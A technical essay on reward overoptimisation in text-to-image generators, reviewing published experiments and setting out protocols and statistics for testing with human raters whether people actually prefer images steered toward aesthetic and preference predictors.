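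### What the image experiment measured

Uehara and colleagues labelled 255,490 photographs from AVA with scores from the LAION predictor, rather than using the photographs' human ratings, and fitted their own, smaller predictor to those scores. They then steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 against the smaller predictor, using prompts such as "cat" and "dog".

The LAION predictor also supplied the "true" reward for the final evaluation. Because it can give a high score to an image that doesn't match the prompt, Uehara and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the requested object was in the picture. The true reward was the LAION score if LLaVA detected the object, and 0 otherwise.

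The table shows results from training with a KL penalty but without the uncertainty penalty. Each row covers 400 images. The last column excludes images that failed the check and is calculated from the published averages.

| Version | Images without the requested object | Average "true" reward | Average LAION score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First save | 0 | 6.23 | 6.23 |
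| Second save | 0 | 6.87 | 6.87 |
| Third save | 50 | 6.48 | 7.41 |
| Fourth save | 389 | 0.20 | 7.27 |

The "true" reward rises and then collapses, as expected from overoptimisation, but the fall comes almost entirely from the zeros given to images that no longer showed the requested object. Among images that still showed it, the third version's scored higher than ever, and the last version's eleven scored nearly as high. The experiment therefore detected lost content, which is a failure, but it couldn't have detected a garish cat that people liked less than the original, because its only measure of beauty was the LAION score.

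Both versions of BRAID achieved a higher "true" reward than training without the uncertainty penalty, and the calculated version kept its lead over a wide range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the penalty helps when one predictor learns from another. Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about human raters.

First, the reward was probably easy to learn. Uehara and colleagues intended the smaller network to make the task harder, but the standard LAION predictor computes a weighted sum, which even a small network can represent closely. A network may not be able to represent human taste as closely.

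The second is that they used the "true" reward to choose which saved version of each generator to compare. This is fair between the methods because all of them benefited, but an engineer with only a fixed set of ratings couldn't choose a version this way. The choice makes a large difference, as the average in the table falls from 6.87 at the second save to 0.20 at the fourth. They also checked LLaVA against human evaluators and found no errors, but they apparently used ordinary Stable Diffusion images rather than heavily steered ones.

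### A protocol

An engineer with the LAION predictor's training data and a budget for human comparisons could test all three kinds of generalisation together.

1. Hide the photographs with the highest predicted scores, as described for AVA. Hide one entire kind of image as well. The AI-generated pictures in SAC are a natural choice, but as most have a single vote, people should rate a sample of them again.
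2. Fit the predictor to the remaining labels and compare its scores with people's ratings in both hidden sets.
3. Steer one copy of the generator against this predictor. Steer another towards winter scenes until it is about as many nats from the base model.
4. Generate images at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, using both the training prompts and new ones, and the same starting noise throughout.
5. Sort the aesthetic images using the earlier plot of predicted scores against distance from the labelled images. This separates images of a familiar kind with ordinary scores, those of a familiar kind with scores above the labels, and those of an unfamiliar kind.
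6. Ask people to compare each image with the base model's image for the same prompt, and with the image at the next lower strength.

Step 6 includes the second comparison because a generator can pass its best point and still beat the base model. In the lighting example, average preference is 4 for the base model, 8 at the peak and 7 beyond it. Comparing only with the base model would show that people prefer the steered images at both later points, but would miss the drop from 8 to 7.

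| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The aesthetic and winter scores both rise on new prompts | Steering transfers between prompts, which is no evidence about preference |
| People prefer the steered images on the training prompts but not on new ones | The change suits some subjects only, so the engineer should limit steering to those or train on more prompts |
| Ratings level off among the hidden high-scoring photographs | The direction fails even for real photographs, so the generator should stay below those scores |
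| Predictions hold for the hidden photographs, but people reject steered images with similar scores | The predictor can rank existing pictures, but the optimiser has found features that it overrates |
| People prefer high-scoring images of a familiar kind but not those of an unfamiliar kind | Higher scores are worth pursuing, with a penalty for distance from the labels |
| People prefer each strength to the one below it, including among images of an unfamiliar kind | The gain extrapolates, at least up to a strength of 2 and for the kinds of image tested |

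## Measuring whether people prefer the results

Asking people is the slowest and most expensive part of the work, so it makes sense to discard a generator's worst versions first by scoring their images with a second predictor that was not used to train the generator. If the second predictor's score falls while the optimised score rises, something has probably gone wrong.

*GDRO* (2026) describes a generator that was trained with Flow-GRPO to produce legible text and reached a reward of 1.0 by making its lettering oversized. UnifiedReward gave these images lower scores. It rates the whole image for agreement with the prompt, coherence and style, so oversized lettering alone doesn't raise its score.

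### Predictors that make the same mistakes

When a generator has been optimised for the aesthetic score, HPS and PickScore are the obvious other scores to check, but they are much less independent. All three use CLIP features, and Hong and colleagues group them together as rewards for aesthetics and human preference. Their labels also came from similar people, many of whom were already using image generators.

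Suppose an engineer keeps the highest-scoring of several wolf images that people like equally, so its lead of 0.6 is entirely error. If a second predictor's errors are normally distributed with the same spread and have a correlation of 0.7 with the first predictor's, on average it will give that image a lead of 0.42, which looks like confirmation. If the errors were uncorrelated, the expected lead would be 0.

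In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, against HPSv2.1 with several methods, including two of their own, Direct-Align and SRPO. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human test. Five people rated each generator's image for each of 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail. The aesthetic score comes from Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, a newer model than LAION's.

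| Generator | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.289 | 5.87 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.90 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 5.73 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.02 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 6.03 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 6.19 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 29.4% |

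ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised all four scores, but people rated fewer of their images excellent. With 2,500 ratings per generator, chance would typically move each percentage by about half a point, or a full point if the five raters always agreed. ReFL's decline is probably real, but DRaFT-LV's could easily be noise. Either way, scores from three predictors not used in the optimisation rose together without any gain in the human ratings.

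Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. They also cite earlier findings that such models share a preference for smooth images with little detail. Shared CLIP features can't fully explain this preference, because ImageReward builds on BLIP. A second predictor might therefore penalise a purple cast but still reward the loss of detail.

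The SRPO row shows the opposite failure. SRPO scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and optimises the difference. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not change, but the share of excellent ratings rose more than fivefold. Ranking the generators by that score would have put the one people liked best at the bottom, level with the base model. SRPO's developers ran this test themselves and wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so an outside replication would be valuable.

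A large vision-language model is a more flexible judge, but two such models can give conflicting results. Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 to compare steered versions of FLUX.2-dev with the base model, and the two judges ranked two of the versions in opposite orders. The version trained only on the team's own preference reward won 51% of comparisons under Gemini and 42% under GPT-5.4, while the version trained only on PickScore won 46% and 52%.

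When a paper reports a win rate, it also matters who voted. *MIRA* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the judge and instructs it to choose the image that maximises the reward without departing from the prompt. Such a judge may choose the image with the higher proxy score simply because it was told to.

Predictors not used in training are still useful for rejecting a generator. When Deng and colleagues let DDPO run too long, PickScore and HPSv2 both dropped well below the base model's level. A rise in these scores is much weaker evidence that people prefer the results, so an engineer who sees one needs human raters to judge the images.

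### Setting up the comparison

In the basic test, the steered generator and the base model receive the same prompts, and people see one image from each, side by side. The raters don't know which generator made which image, and the left-right order is random. Nobody should hand-pick the images. The prompts should resemble what users will ask for, and should not have been used to train the generator or to choose which saved version to keep.

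A few pairs in which both images come from the base model make a good control. Raters should pick the left-hand image in about half of them, and a rater who nearly always picks the left one isn't looking carefully.

Raters shouldn't have a stake in the result. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) sensibly uses separate questions for text accuracy and visual quality, but its annotator was one of the paper's authors. Someone who has spent months with a generator can often recognise its style in unlabelled images.

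It helps to ask raters about looks and prompt fit separately, because aesthetic steering can make an image look better while losing part of what the prompt describes. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues asked three questions: which image people preferred given the prompt, which was more visually appealing regardless of the prompt, and which fitted the text better. It is probably best to ask about looks before showing the prompt, since a rater who notices a missing object may score the image lower on every question.

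The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a smaller experiment, Shen and colleagues asked annotators whether any of three images looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, and told them to mark the worst one as hacked. This is a reasonable way to look for known faults, but it would be a poor way to measure preference because raters would learn in advance that strong colour is a fault.

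The engineer should decide how to count ties before seeing the results. In an image-editing test by Wallace and colleagues, people preferred the trained model's edit 65% of the time and the base model's 24%, with 11% ties. The trained model's win rate is 65% if ties count as losses, 70.5% if they count as half a win, and 73% if the engineer leaves them out.

Majority votes can also make a preference look stronger. Wallace and colleagues collected five votes on each pair and counted the image with at least three as the winner. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the steered image, it will win the majority on

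10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

of pairs. Neither figure is wrong, but they answer different questions, and comparing one paper's majority result with another's single votes would be misleading.

### How many comparisons

A win rate of 60% from 50 comparisons could easily be luck. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

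n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

When one generator's lead over another is half as large, detecting it takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A test with 200 comparisons is therefore enough to detect a clear improvement but will usually miss a small one, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that the generators are equally good.

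Votes on the same two images are not independent, because people partly agree, so five votes on one pair carry less information than five votes on different pairs. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same image 65% of the time. If we code a vote for one image as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, the product of two votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so its average is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. When the overall win rate is near 50%, this is about equal to the correlation between votes.

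With m votes per pair and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same pair, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five votes per pair this factor is 2.2, so matching the precision of 194 independent comparisons takes about 430 votes on 86 pairs. One vote on each of 194 pairs gives the same precision in less than half the rating time and covers more prompts. Repeated votes are useful when the engineer wants to know how much people disagree.

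The raters have to be numerous as well. One person who judges 194 pairs gives a precise estimate of that person's taste.

### Choosing a strength

Testing a method at only one strength can lead to the wrong conclusion about it. In the following invented example, an engineer has trained a LoRA adapter on the aesthetic score and uses it to generate images at five strengths. The base model's average score is 5.9. At each strength, people compare 800 steered images with the base model's images for the same prompts, with one vote per pair.

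| Adapter strength | Proxy score | Win rate, overall | Win rate, looks | Win rate, prompt faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 59% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 66% | 69% | 48% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 58% | 70% | 39% |
| 1.25 | 7.4 | 45% | 64% | 28% |

The proxy score keeps rising as the strength increases, but the overall win rate peaks at a strength of 0.75. With 800 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The leads of 7 points over a strength of 0.5 and 8 points over a strength of 1 are therefore unlikely to be chance, so the engineer should choose 0.75.

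The separate questions show that the decline comes from reduced faithfulness to the prompt. On looks alone, strengths of 0.75 and 1 are practically tied, and full strength still beats the base model. On faithfulness, the 48% at 0.75 could be due to chance, but the 39% at full strength is a clear loss. Full strength might be just as good for applications that don't need to follow the prompt closely, such as making abstract backgrounds.

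Steering would have looked like a failure if the engineer had tested only a strength of 1.25. Testing only 0.25 would have shown a small gain, which might have encouraged the engineer to use a much stronger setting.

Luck usually inflates the highest of several noisy results a little, so the engineer should repeat the comparison at 0.75 on a few hundred new prompts before quoting a figure. Searching for a better setting, such as 0.7, is rarely worthwhile. If people preferred 0.7 to 0.75 only 52% of the time, detecting the difference would take about 4,900 direct comparisons. When two strengths are too close to tell apart, the weaker one is the safer choice because it keeps the images closer to the base model's.

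The whole experiment has 4,000 comparisons, which take about 22 hours to rate at 20 seconds each. Most projects that can pay for the training can also afford the rating.

### What published tests found

In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) came close to optimising an aesthetic predictor alone. They trained a small language model, Promptist, to rewrite users' prompts for Stable Diffusion. Its reward was the gain in LAION's aesthetic score plus a relevance term, min(20 × CLIP similarity − 5.6, 0), with a KL penalty. The relevance term is negative below a similarity of 0.28 and zero above it, so it discourages losing the subject without rewarding extra faithfulness.

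In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity together. For their main result, Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO, which learns directly from 851,293 human choices between two images instead of from a reward model. It trains the network to improve on the base model's denoising more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. The table also includes Xu and colleagues' original test of ReFL and the work of Ban and colleagues.

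| Method | Target | Raters and sample | Result against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | Aesthetic score and relevance | Three annotators, two images from each prompt | Annotators generally preferred its images to those from users' own prompts |
| ReFL | ImageReward | Annotators, 466 user prompts and 90 designed ones | 58.8% and 58.5% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Human choices | Mechanical Turk workers, five votes per pair, 1,632 and 3,200 prompts | 70.0% and 64.7% by majority |
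| TextCraftor | Four scores combined | Annotators, 1,632 prompts | 71.7% |
| Ban and colleagues | Preference reward and checklists | Users of the Arena website, blind votes | 69 Elo points, or about 60% |

In Promptist, the most relevant case, rewriting one set of user prompts raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, and annotators found the images more pleasing. Prompts that people had improved by hand scored 5.87. Promptist's lead over these was smaller than its lead over the original prompts in both the scores and the human test, as one would expect if the score tracks preference in this range. But the raters compared how the images looked, so the test doesn't establish whether users got what they had asked for.

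In the TextCraftor paper, Li and colleagues also tested an automatic tool that adds descriptive words to a prompt, which raised the aesthetic score from 5.26 to 5.71. Their annotators judged image quality and agreement with the prompt in a single question, and chose TextCraftor over this tool 81.3% of the time. We can roughly estimate how the tool would do against the base model with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each generator a strength and treats the odds of winning as the ratio of two strengths. TextCraftor's odds of beating the base model are 2.5 to 1 and its odds of beating the tool are 4.3 to 1, so the tool would beat the base model only about 37% of the time, despite its higher aesthetic score. Perhaps the extra words made the images prettier but less faithful to the prompt, though we can't tell because the annotators didn't judge the two separately.

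ReFL's two win rates are almost equal, but the one from the larger set of prompts is stronger evidence. If each prompt gave one independent comparison, 58.8% on 466 prompts would be nearly four standard errors above 50%, while 58.5% on 90 prompts would be only 1.6 above. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, a rival method that repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images. Its win rate on the user prompts was 50% after one round, 31% after two and 21% after three. This is one of the few measurements of human preference at several strengths of optimisation, and stopping after the first round would have avoided most of the damage. However, repeated training on a generator's own output can degrade images for other reasons, so overoptimisation may not explain the whole decline.

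Diffusion-DPO's lead is smaller in individual votes than in the majority votes shown in the table. If workers were equally likely to favour it on every pair, winning the majority vote on 70.0% and 64.7% of pairs would correspond to about 61% and 58% of individual votes. On the first set of prompts, the results for visual appeal and prompt fit were similar to those for overall preference, so the gain in visual appeal didn't come with a worse fit to the prompt.

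Wallace and colleagues also used the method with the aesthetic predictor, instead of people, determining the winner of each pair. The aesthetic score rose and CLIP similarity fell, but they evaluated the images only with other predictors. They did ask people to compare images from a version trained on PickScore labels, which won 63.3% of comparisons, against 59.8% for a version trained on the original human votes. Training on a predictor's labels can therefore produce images that people prefer, at least when the predictor takes the prompt into account.

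The most recent result, from Ban and colleagues, comes from live votes on prompts that Arena's users wrote. Their approach gained 69 Elo points for one generator and 19.5 for Ideogram 4, a stronger one. The expected win rate for an Elo difference of D points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so these gains correspond to win rates of about 60% and 53%. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the gains are 69 ± 19 and 19.5 ± 14 points. Ban and colleagues' evidence that the versions trained on a preference reward alone deteriorated comes from model judges, because they didn't put those versions to a public vote.

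None of these tests directly compares a base model with a generator steered on an aesthetic predictor alone, but two other comparisons allow an indirect estimate. Xu and colleagues used different scores to pick the top three images from sets of 9, 25 or 64, and had annotators compare the selections. ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time and beat the LAION predictor's 69.8% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, ignoring ties, these figures imply that the LAION predictor's selections would beat random ones about 59% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that mild selection by aesthetic score helps a little.

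The other estimate uses a DDPO generator trained on the aesthetic score. People preferred TextCraftor's images to this generator's 66.2% of the time. Using TextCraftor as the common comparison, the DDPO generator would beat the base model in about 56% of pairs. But its average aesthetic score on those prompts was 5.14, below the base model's 5.26. A higher average score therefore can't explain its estimated advantage, and the estimate is weak evidence about whether score gains make people prefer the images.

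### Whose preference the votes measure

In all of these results, people were judging images they had just seen. A vivid picture may win because it stands out beside a plainer one, much as a television in its brightest mode stands out in a shop but becomes tiring at home. Wallace and colleagues say their raters' most common preference was for energetic and dramatic images, a preference that might fade. An engineer could check by letting people keep one image from each pair as a desktop background and asking a week later whether they still want it. This takes longer, but even a hundred people would be enough to reveal a large reversal in preference.

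Disagreement between raters also limits how high a win rate can go. If voters split in the same proportion on every pair, 65% agreement implies a split of about 77 to 23, because 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65. A generator that always made the image most voters preferred would then win only 77% of individual votes. Shen and colleagues quote agreement of just 59.7% for the data behind HPSv2, which implies a ceiling of about 72%. The ceiling would be higher for pairs with more obvious differences.

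A 60% win rate could mean that everyone slightly prefers the steered images, or that 60% of people always choose them and 40% never do. To find out which, the engineer can give each of 40 raters 20 pairs and calculate a win rate for each person. If everyone had the same 60% preference, the standard deviation of these win rates would be about 11 percentage points. With two opposed groups, it would be about 49. In that case, a single steering strength is unlikely to suit both groups, and letting users set the strength would be better.

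How researchers choose and train raters affects the result too. In Shen and colleagues' test, experts calibrated the annotators and resolved discrepancies between their scores. This makes the ratings more consistent but also moves them towards the experts' idea of a good image. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on votes from Arena and tested the generator on Arena, so their gain reflects the preferences of that site's users.

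Comparing one image with another can't reveal a loss of variety. When Li and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score without the CLIP term, the generator tended towards one kind of image. To detect this, the engineer can show people eight images from each generator for the same prompt and ask which set they would rather choose from. A second comparison, with eight different prompts, would test for variety across subjects.

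## Correcting the predictor with new evidence

When voters prefer a weaker steering setting, the engineer can release that version. Their votes also label images unlike those the predictor was trained on. Retraining the predictor on these labels can correct the direction of steering, which early stopping and KL penalties leave unchanged.

### Labelling the steered images

In the lighting example, raters saw pictures with drama x = 0, 1 and 2, and the fitted line rose by 4 per unit. Suppose steering has moved the average picture to x = 4, and people now rate pictures at x = 3, 4 and 5. Their average ratings are 9, 8 and 5, so the new fitted line falls by 2 per unit. If each vote has a variance of 2, 25 votes at each point give the slope a standard error of 0.2. Seventy-five votes on pictures near the current average are therefore enough to show that steering has gone too far.

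The new labels help only if the predictor can represent the information in them. The table shows the results after the engineer refits the predictor with these labels and steers the base model again under the same penalty, β = 1.33.

| Fit | Score | Average drama | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, old labels | 0.33 + 4x | 4 | 7 |
| Line, old and new labels | 3.33 + x | 1.75 | 6.4 |
| Parabola, old and new labels | 6x − x² | 2.2 | 8.0 |

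Refitting the line makes the result worse. The line averages a steep rise and a later fall, so it is now too flat where steering begins. It also still rises without limit, so a weaker penalty would bring the overshoot back. The parabola avoids both problems because it is steeper at the start and eventually falls.

LAION's predictor is also a weighted sum of the embedding's 768 numbers, so new labels alone may not repair it. Adding every square and pairwise product of those numbers would let it represent a curve, but would require 295,296 extra weights. A simpler repair keeps the old score s and fits people's ratings with a + b·s + c·s², which has only three constants. The fitted curve shows where preference peaks along the steered path, but it can't separate the effect of better lighting from that of the 400 useless changes that accompany it, because they all rise together with the score.

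As with the signatures on paintings, separating the two requires images in which they vary independently. The sample should therefore include base-model images, several steering strengths and some edited pairs. A full loop could run like this:

1. Steer until the score has risen modestly, then generate images at several strengths, including zero.
2. Ask people to compare them, and set aside a fifth of the votes.
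3. Refit the predictor to the old labels and the remaining new ones.
4. Test it on the votes set aside, looking especially at the highest-scoring pairs. If it does no better than chance there, collect more labels before steering again.
5. Steer again from the base model, so that faults the old predictor rewarded don't carry over.
6. Ask people to compare the new generator with the previous one, and stop when they no longer prefer it.

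Five rounds of 2,000 comparisons, at 20 seconds per comparison, take about 56 hours of rating. Each round also needs a new training run, and the engineer has to wait for the votes. The labels become less useful when a new base model arrives, because its images will differ from the ones people rated.

### Learning rules from the predictor's mistakes

For images, the published evidence is mostly about parts of this loop. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, tested whether it helps to concentrate on examples the predictor gets wrong. Their predictor is a weighted list of written rules, which it learns from only 256 human choices between two images:

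1. A language model that can see images explains why people preferred one image of each pair, and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. A smaller vision-language model judges whether each image satisfies each rule. Its probability of answering "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human choices. A penalty on the size of the weights removes redundant rules, and the program keeps up to 20 with positive weights.
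4. The program picks 16 pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, and the language model writes new rules to cover them. The process runs for ten rounds.

The reward is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀, where pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for rule i and wᵢ is that rule's weight.

Choosing misranked pairs instead of random ones raised accuracy on an outside benchmark from 60.3% to 61.3% with one source of preferences, and from 59.4% to 61.0% with another. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, so gains this small could be due to chance. The misranked pairs also came from existing collections rather than from the generator under training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of labelling steered images.

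The evidence that the rules make a better target is stronger. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS built on a vision-language model. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The table compares this generator with one trained on rules learned from HPSv3's own preference data. Both benchmarks in the table test how well images follow short and long prompts.

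| Generator | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Trained on the rules | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training against HPSv3 improved one benchmark and worsened the other, so the snowball picture isn't typical of all its results. Training against the rules gave better results on both. HPSv3 matches people's preferences on 74.0% of its own test pairs, while the rules match them on 63.9%. HPSv3 was therefore more accurate on familiar examples but worse to optimise against, as was also true of the more accurate judge of creative writing.

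In a human test, 30 annotators chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the base model, and the others came from generators trained on an ordinary reward model, on rules from an earlier method, and on the new rules. Annotators chose the image from the generator trained on the new rules 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The published interval of 40.7% to 48.9% seems to treat all 600 choices as independent, although all 30 annotators judged the same images. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, as in the ImageReward data, the margin is about 13 points either way, which still excludes 25%.

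Each image needs 20 calls to the vision-language model, which Kao and colleagues estimate require roughly 3,400 times as much arithmetic as a CLIP-based predictor.

### TextNorm: recalibrating a score with other prompts

Before these rule-based rewards, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, proposed a repair that leaves the predictor's weights alone. Their method, TextNorm, concerns prompt faithfulness and not looks. It compares an image's score for the user's prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else:

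exp(s(x, c₀)/τ) / [exp(s(x, c₀)/τ) + exp(s(x, c₁)/τ) + … + exp(s(x, c_m)/τ)]

Here s(x, c) is the predictor's score for image x with prompt c. The user's prompt is c₀, and c₁ to c_m are the contrasting prompts, which come from simple rules or a language model. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in score counts.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of two dogs" and τ is 0.1. One image scores 1.2 for that prompt but also 1.1 for "a photo of three dogs", so its normalised score is 0.73. Another scores 1.0 and 0.7 for the same two prompts, which gives 0.95. The second image ranks higher despite its lower raw score because the gap between its scores for two dogs and three is larger.

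Kim and colleagues also combined two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore. They normalised both scores, averaged them and, for some prompts, subtracted λ times their variance. Normalised scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, so λ = 1 gives 0.66. BRAID's uncertainty penalty is similar, but uses several predictors fitted to the same labels.

To test the method, the researchers generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Of these prompts, 100 were varied, 150 asked for a specific number of objects and 300 combined two kinds of object. Three people judged whether each of the 27,500 images matched its prompt, and at least two said yes for 41.6% of the images.

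The main measure was how often a matching image outscored a mismatching one for the same prompt. PickScore alone reached 76.4%. Normalising with suitable prompts raised this to 78.0%, but random prompts lowered it to 64.1%. Adding ImageReward and the variance penalty raised it to 82.2%, so most of the gain came with the second model. Kim and colleagues lightly tuned the temperature and the penalty on this same benchmark, which may slightly inflate the result.

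They then trained Stable Diffusion on the new reward in two ways and asked three annotators to compare 60 sets of four images. The gentler method fine-tunes the generator on its own best images. With this method, TextNorm had about twice as many wins as losses on prompt faithfulness against each of the base model, ImageReward and PickScore, and image quality was similar. With DDPO, the advantage in faithfulness was larger but image quality suffered. The sets seem to cover only the 30 prompts used in training, so they provide little evidence about performance on new prompts.

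Kim and colleagues suspect that quality suffered because the benchmark's annotators mainly judged faithfulness. The formula may also explain the drop. If an attractive image gains the same bonus a for every prompt, exp(a/τ) multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. TextNorm therefore removes any reward for beauty that doesn't depend on the prompt, so strong optimisation can make images less attractive without lowering the score.

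For the same reason, TextNorm can't correct LAION's predictor. The predictor never receives the prompt, so an image's m + 1 scores are all equal and TextNorm gives every image 1/(m + 1).

### When several rewards share a target

Averaging predictors helps less when they make the same mistakes. If k predictors have errors with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one predictor. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging two predictors reduces the error variance to 85% of a single predictor's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 70%.

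*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* looks for the trouble elsewhere, in the target. Earlier methods minimise a loss of the form

C − (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)

where the R's are the rewards, the w's are their weights and C is the same constant for every prompt. A good picture of a plain white wall may never score as high as a good picture of a carnival. The paper argues that a target suited to the carnival pushes the wall past the best score that a sound picture of it could reach, leaving only faults that raise the score.

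Prompts surely do differ in this way, but the constant C can't be the cause. It drops out when we differentiate the loss, so the generator receives the same gradient for any C. The loss has no point at which optimisation should stop. A target score for each prompt can supply one, provided that the gradient shrinks as the score approaches the target.

The proposed method works as follows:

1. The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, makes 50 images for each prompt, and four reward models score them.
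2. The program keeps the score vectors that no other image's scores dominate. These form the prompt's Pareto frontier.
3. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the frontier so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The gradient then moves the images' scores towards those points.
4. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with examples of each reward's typical faults. If it recognises a fault, the program drops that reward and returns to an earlier save.
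5. Once the remaining rewards seem stable, the program builds the frontier from the generator's current images, so the target can rise.

In the run the paper describes, the HPS reward failed first, producing oversaturated colour and vertical stripes at step 200. Removing it allowed training to continue long enough to expose a fault in CLIP, which began to produce blurred, pixelated texture at step 600. The other two rewards, ICT and HP, lasted to the end.

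Ten annotators compared the images on prompts from a public collection. They preferred the new method to the base model 76.3% of the time, to training on HP alone 61.3%, and to a weighted mixture of all four rewards 79.6%. The paper mentions 300 prompts, but all the published percentages match fractions with a denominator of 93, which suggests that each is based on about 93 decisions. The standard error would then be about 5 percentage points, so the lead over HP alone is much less certain than the other two.

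It is unclear whether the prompt-specific targets caused the improvement. Images beat the base model's on both ICT and HP 26% to 30% of the time for mixtures with the usual constant, and 28% to 30% of the time with prompt-specific targets but no optimal transport. The full method reached 48%, but by the end of training it used only those two rewards, so dropping the weaker rewards probably explains part of the gain.

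An aesthetic predictor gave almost the same average score to images from the new method (6.36) and from HPS training (6.34), yet annotators preferred the new method's images 74.2% of the time.

### Preference votes, checklists and vetoes

The most complete attempt at a combined reward is the October 2026 recipe of Ban and colleagues. Its preference model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on about five million votes, with small random changes to colour, brightness and pixel noise to discourage it from relying on such details. Two checklists accompany the model, one for whether the image contains what the prompt requested and one for whether it is free of unwanted additions.

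The program rescales each of the three scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within a batch, then adds them with equal weights. The second checklist counts only for prompts that leave little creative freedom. When its designers applied it to every prompt, the win rate against the base model fell from 64.2% to 60.5%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

Detectors for known hacks act as vetoes. If one finds garbled text, for example, the program replaces the preference score z with the smaller of z and 0. An image with a preference score of 1.5 and a content score of 0.5 then gets a total of 0.5 instead of 2. Clean text adds nothing to the score by itself, so training doesn't reward the generator for satisfying the detector. Adding the detectors' verdicts as an ordinary reward lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%.

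| Reward used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Unwanted additions checked too | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Vetoes added | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The combination scores higher than either part alone with both judges. The check on unwanted additions adds 5 points with Gemini as the judge and almost nothing with GPT-5.4. All the figures come from the best of five saved versions, selected using Gemini on the same prompts, so the Gemini column is probably a little too high.

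The vetoes came from something close to a repair loop. The team trained a generator, examined 205 of its failures, found garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism, wrote detectors for both and trained again. The repair changed which images failed more than how many. Out of 1,000 prompts, the first generator clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the repaired one on 234. Only 92 of these losses were on the same prompts, so 112 old losses disappeared and 142 new ones appeared. Clean lettering decided 9% of the repaired generator's wins, up from 3%. The team trained each configuration only once, and two runs with the same reward would also differ somewhat, so the detectors may not have caused all the new losses.

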